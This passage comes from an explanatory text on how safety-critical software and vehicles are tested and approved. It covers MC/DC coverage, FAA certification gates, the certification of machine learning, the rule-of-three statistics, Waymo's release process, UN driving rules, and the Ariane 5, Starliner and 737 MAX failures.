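armed AND (weight OR wheel speed)

There are eight combinations of the three conditions. MC/DC, which has to show the separate effect of each condition, needs only four:

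| Test | Armed | Weight | Wheel speed | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilots armed the spoilers, so they show the effect of that condition. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for weight, and tests 3 and 4 for wheel speed. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the minimum as *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions. Ten conditions therefore need at least 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

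Suppose a programmer writes AND in place of OR. Decision coverage requires only one test in which the spoilers rise and one in which they stay down. An engineer could satisfy it by testing with all three conditions true and then with only "armed" false, and the faulty code would pass both tests. Test 4 exposes the error because the spoilers fail to rise.

MC/DC also has gaps. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes (armed AND weight) OR wheel speed, the code passes all four tests, but the spoilers will rise whenever the wheels turn fast, even when they are not armed. Changing test 2 to "not armed, no weight, wheels fast" would catch the error. Both sets of tests achieve full MC/DC, so whether the engineers find the fault depends on which set they happen to choose.

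In a survey reported in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many developers of aviation software considered the criterion difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Meeting it took about 40% of the total testing time for the control software of the HETE-2 satellite, but it also exposed errors that testing to a weaker criterion could not have found.

Car makers also use MC/DC and link tests to requirements, but aviation is stricter about the order of work. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and only then measure which code ran. If the tests miss a line, engineers are not supposed to add a test just to reach it, because the gap may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code does something no requirement calls for. ISO 26262 only recommends MC/DC, whereas DO-178C makes it an objective that a company must satisfy before the regulator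 will accept level A software.

Neither measure helps if the requirement is wrong. The spoiler rule above simplifies the one used on the Airbus A320 in 1993. That year, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and heavy rain. It touched down on one side first, and the wet runway kept its wheels from spinning up, so the spoilers stayed down for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died, though the software had done what its requirements specified.

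### Who can stop the programme

The FAA examines the software in four reviews, which it calls stages of involvement (SOI). Other gates apply to the aircraft and its test flights.

| Gate | What the company must show | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| SOI 1, planning | Its plans would satisfy DO-178C | FAA software specialist or delegate |
| SOI 2, development | Requirements, design and code follow the plans | FAA software specialist or delegate |
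| SOI 3, verification | Tests cover the requirements and the code | FAA software specialist or delegate |
| Flight readiness review | Aircraft, crew and test plan are ready for first flight | The company's review board |
| Conformity inspection | The test article matches its design | FAA inspector or delegate |
| Type inspection authorization | The aircraft is likely to comply, and is safe for FAA crews | FAA certification office |
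| SOI 4, final review | The finished software meets every objective | FAA software specialist or delegate |

The second and third reviews usually take place when the relevant work is about half done. A reviewer who finds vague requirements at that point can save the company from writing thousands of tests against them. Reviewers can refuse to accept the evidence needed for certification, but they can't order the engineers to stop working. The delegates are often the manufacturer's own employees, which drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

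The company decides whether the aircraft is ready for its first flight at a flight readiness review. The review board examines unresolved faults, differences between the aircraft and the laboratory version, weather limits and emergency plans. The test pilots can refuse to fly. Separately, the prototype may not take off without an experimental airworthiness certificate from the FAA.

A conformity inspection guards against testing one design and certifying another. The company declares that the test article matches its drawings, and an inspector checks the part numbers, materials, wiring and software versions against them. If the iron bird has an older valve than the design specifies, its results may be poor evidence of how the aircraft will behave. Engineers then have to explain why the difference doesn't matter or repeat the test. The requirement applies to laboratory tests as well as flights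 whenever a company wants to use the results for certification.

By the time of the type inspection authorization, the company has usually flown the aircraft for many months. The FAA's staff follow its order *Type Certification* (2023) to review the company's results and decide whether the agency's own pilots and engineers should begin the official flights. The FAA can withhold the authorization for years, as it did with Boeing's 777X. The aircraft first flew in January 2020, and that December one pitched without a command from its pilots. In May 2021 the FAA refused Boeing's request, citing this event and incomplete data, and it did not authorize the first official flights until July 2024.

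Under US rules, the company must also suspend certification flights if its test pilot is unable or unwilling to make one, or if a defect would make further flights too dangerous or their data meaningless. It can resume them only after showing that it has corrected the problem.

American car makers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts after sale, through recalls such as Tesla's. European authorities approve a car's design before sale, but they are usually less involved in its development than aviation regulators are in an aircraft's. An aircraft maker has to persuade outsiders while the design is still changing. This is slow, but the outsiders may catch a bad plan before anyone builds on it.

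### What regulators permit for machine learning

The scheme assumes that engineers write down what the software should do and then write code to do it. A neural network instead learns its behaviour from training data. Code coverage is also almost worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through all of the network's neurons. The network could still give a dangerous answer to a different input.

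The FAA has dealt with this one project at a time. Its first cases include a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins documented the network's design, training data, test results and operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work). The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. Because the pilot decides whether to take the advice, the function is only level D, which requires no code coverage. The project therefore avoids the coverage problem and most of the danger, so the agreement is weak evidence that the same approach would work for flight controls.

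The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules first. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially reject any application with machine learning in a level A or B item. It will also accept only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and training must be complete before the model flies. Companies must show that the data represent the conditions of use and quantify how well the model performs on new inputs. If they move the model to different hardware, they must determine which evidence is still valid.

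Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as ruling out learning during operation for now. Updates must go through a controlled change process. The FAA likewise limits its first approvals to models that stay fixed once in service. Both positions help keep test results applicable to the model that flies, because a model that kept learning would start to differ from the tested version on its first flight.

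EASA also classifies AI systems by how much they do without a person, on a scale separate from the levels A to E. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). EASA published its first proposed rules, which cover Levels 1 and 2, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. Draft guidance from June 2026 extends to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but it does not authorise the use of such systems in flight.

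The industry's own standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date, while EUROCAE, the European partner, has listed the end of the year. The first edition will cover only fixed models trained by supervised learning. In a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues set out a different approach, based on three "overarching properties". The company would argue that it has defined the right behaviour, that the system behaves that way, and that anything else the system does is harmless. This approach does not rely on code coverage, but the third claim is especially hard to support for a neural network.

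A neural network that controlled the aircraft directly would normally be level A, so EASA would not accept it today, and the FAA would have to agree on new kinds of evidence. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 systems before 2035, and that it expects to wait until 2050 to approve systems that people cannot override.

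## How much evidence is enough to pass a gate?

Boeing waited more than three years for the FAA to authorize official test flights of the 777X, while Tesla tested and released its braking correction overnight. In both cases somebody had to decide whether the evidence was good enough to go on. A sound gate has five parts:

- a claim about how the system will behave in the next stage
- acceptance criteria, which the team fixes before it sees the results
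- evidence that bears on the claim
- a person with the authority to refuse
- a rule for what happens after a failure.

Suppose a company wants to move a self-driving shuttle from a proving ground to a university campus, with a safety driver on board. It claims that the shuttle will fail to brake for fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who cross in front of it. The safety driver can deal with an occasional miss, so the claim may be strong enough for this move, though it would be far too weak for a shuttle with nobody at the controls. The criterion is 3,000 staged crossings without a failure, and the evidence is the log of those crossings. The head of safety can refuse the move, and their bonus should not depend on the launch date. After a failure, the engineers must find the cause, fix it and restart the count from zero.

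### What a clean record shows

The figure of 3,000 comes from a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the shuttle fails at any one crossing. If the crossings are independent, the chance of *n* crossings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Engineers look for the rate at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

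(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* crossings are all clean, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean crossings the bound is 1% (the exact calculation gives 0.99%), and for 3,000 it is one in 1,000.

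The bound means that a shuttle with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not an estimate of how often the shuttle fails, because a perfect shuttle would produce the same record.

If the shuttle fails once, the engineers need the chance of at most one failure. This adds the *n* ways in which exactly one crossing could go wrong:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

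Write *m* for *n* × *p*, the expected number of failures. For large *n* and small *p*, the equation becomes

e⁻ᵐ × (1 + *m*) = 0.05

The solution is *m* ≈ 4.7, so the bound is about 4.7/*n*. One failure in 3,000 crossings therefore raises it from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. Further failures raise it again:

| Failures | 95% upper bound | Crossings needed for a bound of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
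| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,800 |

A company makes its gate easier to pass if it decides only after seeing a single failure to run another 1,700 or so crossings and use the second row of the table. A shuttle with a true failure rate of exactly one crossing in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the original test, and the extension raises this to about 7.6%. Starting again from zero can be worse if the repairs don't work. Over ten attempts at the test, the same shuttle has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. The company therefore needs to record every attempt and show the failed ones to whoever decides at the gate.

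A strict gate also stops good systems. A shuttle that fails once in 10,000 crossings is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 crossings. If the company plans from the start for about 4,750 crossings and allows one failure, that shuttle passes 92% of the time. The bad shuttle's chance of passing stays at 5%, so the longer test is better if the company can afford it.

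All these figures assume that the crossings are independent and resemble those on the campus. Three thousand crossings by the same dummy in the same light are closer to one trial than to 3,000, and in a simulator that always gives the same output for the same input, they count as one.

### Failures too rare to count

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND. American roads then had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company needs

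*n* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. After one death, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, instead of merely no worse, would take billions. The developers would also have changed the software many times before the test ended, and each change makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the current version.

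Less serious events are easier to count. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires only 3.9 million injury-free miles. A developer can learn about injuries fairly quickly. But fewer minor injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths, because the two may have different causes.

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures, about one per billion flight hours, is much harder to verify by testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA describe the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

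Butler and Finelli also considered ways of shortening the test. Engineers can plot how the time between failures grows as they remove faults, and then extend the curve. But to reach a billion hours, they would have to extend it far beyond any data they could collect. They can also have separate teams write several versions of the software and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often two very reliable versions fail together would take another impossibly long test.

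The argument applies to a system that engineers can judge only by watching it run. Often they also have evidence from the design, which covers inputs that no test has tried. For example, if a steel pin stops a valve from turning too far, engineers should check that the pin is strong enough, but they don't need a billion hours of testing to trust it. Similarly, a mathematical proof can rule out a division by zero in a piece of code.

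Limiting exposure also reduces how much the tests have to show. If a car has driven *n* miles without a failure and the next stage allows *k* more, the expected number of failures in that stage is at most

3 × *k* / *n*

at the 95% bound. With 3 million clean miles behind it and a limit of 100,000 miles ahead, the figure is 0.1. A company can thus justify a small next step on evidence that would not justify an unlimited release. This works only if the new miles resemble the old ones, so a company that moves to a snowy city cannot rely on clean miles from a dry one.

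### From evidence to a safety case

Someone still has to explain how test results, proofs, physical limits and restricted exposure add up to an acceptable risk. A safety case does this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect.

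For the campus shuttle, the broad claim might rest on three others. The shuttle nearly always detects pedestrians, as the staged crossings show. The safety driver can stop it when it misses one, as reaction tests show. It also cannot exceed 20 km/h, because a limiter separate from the driving software cuts the power. The argument must also account for how these claims interact. For example, low sun could blind the camera and the driver at the same time, so it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. A reviewer who notices this can ask for tests at dusk or a ban on driving then.

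People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and that can make them careless. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was already safe. A safety case is worth much more when someone outside the project has tried to find flaws in it.

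### How Waymo decides to release a new version

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described its gate in unusual detail. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria for approving a release. Seven of them show the range:

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | How the system copes when other road users cause a conflict, compared with a reference model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
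| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | How often the system breaks or follows particular traffic rules |
| High severity assessment | Performance where serious injury is likely, and how often the team finds new situations of this kind |
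| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet for new dangers and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service |

The other five cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and the worst plausible effects of software bugs. Several criteria concern the company's procedures more than the car's driving. The count of newly found dangerous situations is a useful addition, because a team that still finds new ones every week has good reason to think its list is incomplete.

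Waymo predicts collision risk from collisions and near-collisions in testing and past service, and from simulations of how events could have turned out differently. For instance, if a test driver took over just before a junction, a simulation can estimate whether the car would have hit anything on its own. Waymo then compares the predicted rates with a human benchmark, which it adjusts to make the comparison fair. National crash figures would be a poor benchmark for a city taxi because they include long motorway journeys. Reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference between the predicted rates and the benchmark, whether the new version is worse than earlier ones, and how it behaves in particular kinds of encounter.

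This method eases the problem that Kalra and Paddock identified, because near-collisions are far more common than deaths and Waymo can use data from earlier versions to assess the new one. But Waymo has to assume that its simulations correctly predict what would have happened and that the older data still apply. Favarò and colleagues accept that some sources of data justify more confidence than others.

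The Waymo paper gives no numerical targets. It recommends that industry and regulators agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after settling which measures to use to add up the remaining risk. That order makes sense, and the paper cites other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of its targets. Still, an outsider cannot tell from the twelve criteria how safe a release has to be, or whether the last release passed easily or narrowly.

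Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each round of evaluation. Every method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments. The Board also decides in which cities and conditions to release the software, at what pace, and up to what total mileage. The mileage limits are a practical use of the exposure calculation above.

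To reduce bias, Waymo has people who did not develop the methods write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it. But everyone who can refuse approval in this scheme works for Waymo, whereas an aircraft maker also has to persuade a regulator.

### The UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two parallel sets of rules for cars that perform the whole driving task. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model for national rules in countries such as the United States, China and Canada. It has no legal force until a country adopts it. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it can be sold.

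Delegates established the first on 24 June by a consensus vote that included the United States, China and the EU, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the negotiations. The second is still pending. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The adopted text is document WP.29/2026/137, with the amendments in WP.29-199-07 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

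Both sets of rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling hazards from development to the end of the vehicle's life. Auditors check this system periodically. The manufacturer must also present a safety case that draws on virtual, track and road tests. Its simulations count as credible only if it understands the limits of the tools, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft. Regulators can judge whether a test environment is suitable and demand more tests if they are not satisfied.

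Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that, after release, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. They add that the rules assume software that does not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road, and require a way to disable the system remotely. A regulator can therefore act on problems reported after release without waiting for the next one.

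In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The draft requires, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that it sets no numerical performance thresholds for such requirements.

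The general standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". A proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard. They could use data on real drivers or a description of good driving behaviour, and the guidance would not favour any approach. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. This is a serious problem because crash figures for all drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so a system could beat the average and still be worse than a careful driver.

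Consumer Reports also warns that a safety case without independent review could become a documentation exercise. It wants companies to report the miles their systems drive as well as their crashes. Without the miles, nobody can calculate a failure rate or an upper bound on it.

Fixed tests are easier to write for a narrow task. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Testers place the smallest object the car is supposed to detect in specified positions, such as behind a curve and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can add scenarios. A list of tests can cover the curves and ramps in a car park but not a whole city, and a manufacturer could tune its software to pass any list it had seen. Choosing a safety case over fixed tests therefore seems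 right for public roads, provided that the reviewers are independent and know enough to challenge it.

Some newer driving systems make that review harder. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing a manoeuvre. Japan is concerned that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If reviewers learn little from the design, the safety case must rely more on testing, which Butler and Finelli showed cannot establish very low failure rates by itself.

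### California's permits and the suspension of Cruise

California put gates between the stages of automated driving long before the UN acted. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. In 2025 the DMV proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles before a company could move an ordinary car to the next permit. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure shows only that failures happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. A test of that length can reveal a system that is plainly not ready, but it provides almost no evidence about the rate of deaths.

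Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed all of these gates by August 2023, when the Commission allowed it to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. By that autumn its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles without killing anyone. The 95% upper bound on their death rate was therefore 60 per 100 million miles, about 55 times the American average, so the record could not distinguish a very safe car from a very dangerous one.

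On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

More miles of driving might not have revealed this fault, because it appeared only when a person was under the car. A design reviewer could have found it by examining the assumptions behind having the car pull over after a collision. Engineers could then have tested those assumptions in simulation.

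On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It declared the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the impact but not of the dragging. Cruise disputed this account. The permit for testing with safety drivers remained valid, so in effect the regulator moved the company back to an earlier stage.

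The DMV could do this only after it learned what had happened, and it depended partly on Cruise for that information. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis the following month.

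## How well do results from one test stage predict the next?

A company can use the rule of three to judge how much a record with no failures shows, provided that the next stage resembles the last one, but often it doesn't. A simulated camera never gets dirty, and a simulated control unit may lack a fault that the real one contains. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between how a system behaves in a test environment and in the real world.

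The gap leads to two kinds of error. In a false pass, a system passes the test but fails in reality, which can endanger people. Software can also produce a false pass by detecting the test, as Volkswagen's diesel software did. In a false failure, a system fails the test but would have worked in reality. This wastes time, and engineers may change software that had nothing wrong with it.

### One small car in four settings

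Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured both errors in Munich in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They ran the same driving software in four settings, using a small model car and a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy of the car and its indoor track).

Two of the settings were SIL and a form of VIL in which the simulator supplied all the sensor data. Motion-capture cameras tracked the real car so that the virtual view matched its position. In mixed reality, the software received the car's real sensor data with virtual obstacles added, much as in Sim-on-Wheels. In the real setting, the obstacles were physical too.

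The team tested two driving systems. The modular system locates obstacles with a depth sensor, plans a path around them and steers along it. The end-to-end system is a single neural network that uses only camera images. The team trained it on 50 laps of real driving.

On an easy course, with two obstacles on straight stretches, both systems completed every run in every setting. On a harder course, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. A run counted as a failure if the car left the lane or hit an obstacle:

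| Setting | What was real | Modular system: failures | End-to-end system: failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | The driving software | 0 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| VIL | The software and the moving car | 2 of 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Mixed reality | Everything except the obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |
| Real | Everything | 4 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

Relying on SIL would have meant approving the system that failed half its real runs and rejecting the one that completed them all. VIL predicted the real results little better, even though it used a real car. The modular system failed twice in VIL, but not where it failed on the real track. In mixed reality, it hit an obstacle at the same place as in the real runs.

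The team then moved to a second room with a different floor, background and lane markings. There the end-to-end system failed all three real runs but none of the three SIL runs. SIL had overestimated this system's failures in the first room and underestimated them in the second, so engineers could not have corrected for the error with a fixed safety margin. Mixed reality again matched the real result, with three failures in three runs.

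### Finding the part responsible

Because the modular system has separate parts, the team could bypass the obstacle detector and give the planner the exact position of each obstacle. Failures on the real track fell from 4 of 8 to 0 of 8, and there were still none in SIL. The average distance between the simulated and real paths, by a measure that follows both from start to finish, fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

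The planning and steering therefore worked, and the failures came from perception. On the real track, the detector picked up the obstacles too late. The simulated depth sensor gave ideal readings, which hid the problem.

The end-to-end system has no separate detector to bypass, but a comparison of images offers a likely explanation. The network was trained on real images, and the simulator's images looked quite different. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of the obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

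This also explains why VIL helped so little. It replaced the car's simulated movement with real movement, but the problem was in the sensor data. When engineers follow the template's first rule and replace simulated parts a few at a time, some replacements may not make the test a better predictor.

The number of runs is small. If failures were equally likely in SIL and on the real track, all four of the modular system's failures would fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. The exact match between mixed reality and reality is partly luck, since two sets of eight runs, each with a true failure rate of 50%, give the same count only about one time in five. The crashes also happened at the same place, which is better evidence that the two stages agree. The end-to-end result on the harder course, five failures against none, is much harder to attribute to chance.

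The experiment also used only one small car, two rooms and a simulator without fully realistic graphics, which may have exaggerated the gap. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-sized cars and industrial simulators. That is plausible, but the experiment's failure rates can't be used to estimate those of a commercial test programme.

### How often a simulated pass holds up

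*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared how three lane-keeping neural networks drove a 1:16-scale car and its digital twin when the camera images were corrupted with effects such as blur, fog and noise. Of the 285 combinations of network and corruption, 58% had equally severe results in both settings, 27% had worse results on the physical car, and 15% had worse results in simulation.

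For a decision at a gate, it is more useful to know how many simulated passes hold up. The networks passed 86 tests in simulation, and 61 of these were also successful on the real track:

61 / 86 ≈ 71%

Across all 285 combinations, the real car completed its lap without leaving the track only 28% of the time. A pass in simulation was therefore informative, but the real car still had almost a three in ten chance of failing after one.

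The simulator could help choose which tests to repeat. The team measured each network's uncertainty by running it several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and recording how much its answers varied. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the simulated passes on the real track would have found 21 of the 25 failures.

By contrast, simulation overestimated the harm from adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network steer wrongly. Results were worse in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and never worse in reality. Noise in real images may disrupt the precisely calculated changes.

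The team trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car, so some of the differences may come from the networks rather than the settings. The Munich experiment avoided this problem by running the same software everywhere.

In October 2026, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues published *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. Of these, 179 proposed ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality, for example with more realistic images or traffic, and 132 compared the two directly. But only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and the survey could not establish how many traced a simulator error through to a wrong test result. Tracing errors that far matters because a more realistic image may not change how the car drives, and a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car is close to its braking limit.

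The survey calls for shared sets of paired simulated and physical runs, showing how often the two disagree in each direction. This seems the right priority, since a figure like the 71% above can only come from such pairs. The survey left out industrial reports, so car makers may already have better data.

### Ariane 5 and the missing unit

Both experiments support the general rule that a test stage provides evidence only about the parts it represents faithfully. Faults in three aerospace programmes went undetected because the tests left out or simplified the relevant parts.

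The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the accident to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's angle and movement. Its software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit format, the size that caused the error in the emergency-braking example. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large for that format and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

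Engineers had run many closed-loop simulations of the whole Ariane 5 flight with much of the real equipment connected, but software modules replaced both inertial units. The project had originally planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated signals. It dropped this plan in 1992, partly because the test electronics could not produce precise enough signals and partly because the units were supposed to have passed their own tests already. But nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory, because their specification did not include it.

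The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical arguments for leaving the real units out of the simulation but thought the decision was wrong. It judged that a less precise simulation with the real units would have been better than a more precise one without them, and could have revealed the fault. After the accident, a simulation that combined the unit's software with the actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

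Before engineers use a stand-in for a real part, they need to check that earlier tests covered the real part under the new conditions. A stand-in normally reproduces what its makers know about the original, so it is unlikely to contain a fault they don't know about. This limitation also applies to the simulated tools developers use to test AI agents.

### Starliner and the gaps between segments

In December 2019 Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. NASA explained after a joint review that the capsule had set its clock from the rocket before the final countdown had established the correct time. The clock was about 11 hours wrong. After separating from the rocket, the capsule did not perform the right manoeuvres and never reached the station.

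Boeing had tested the mission in segments. John Mulholland, who managed the programme, acknowledged in February 2020 that a joint test with the rocket's software had ended at separation, and that a longer run would have exposed the error. A test of the next segment would also miss the error if engineers started it with the clock set correctly. Testing in segments can therefore miss any wrong value that passes from one segment to the next.

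During the flight, engineers searched for similar errors and found one in the software for discarding the service module, the rear section that the capsule sheds before re-entry. The error could have made the discarded module hit the capsule, but they corrected it in time. Laboratory tests had missed it because they replaced the real thruster controller with an emulator, software that imitates a piece of hardware, and the emulator did not match the controller.

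NASA and Boeing's review of Starliner's first spaceflight ended with 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation. According to NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020), they included an end-to-end test before every flight, which Boeing had not done before the first. ClickOrlando's *NASA closes investigation into Boeing Starliner's botched first spaceflight* (2020) reported that the test should use as much flight hardware as possible. SciTechDaily described a five-day simulation in which Boeing rehearsed every phase of its second mission.

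A complete rehearsal still covers only what the laboratory can reproduce. On Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, the propulsion system malfunctioned, and NASA brought the capsule home without them. An investigation later found hardware failures and gaps in qualification testing, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Running the mission software from start to finish provides little evidence about the physical condition of thrusters in orbit.

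### The 737 MAX and the sensor failure nobody simulated

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. Boeing originally designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, where it could move that part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests had begun, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also stopped requiring a second kind of measurement, so a false reading from one angle sensor could now activate MCAS.

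Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. Engineers made the simulated tail move, and the pilots corrected it. But in a 2019 report on the aircraft's safety assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the activation. A false angle reading also sets off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and can trigger warnings that the pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator had to deal only with the tail movement.

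The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019 faced them together. MCAS also reactivated after the pilots countered it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In fault injection, engineers should introduce the original fault wherever possible and let all its effects follow. If they introduce only one effect, they assume the others don't matter. This became more important after the late change to MCAS, which made the function more powerful and easier to activate by mistake. An international panel of aviation regulators later found that the certification documents Boeing gave the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

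### Checking a simulator against measurements

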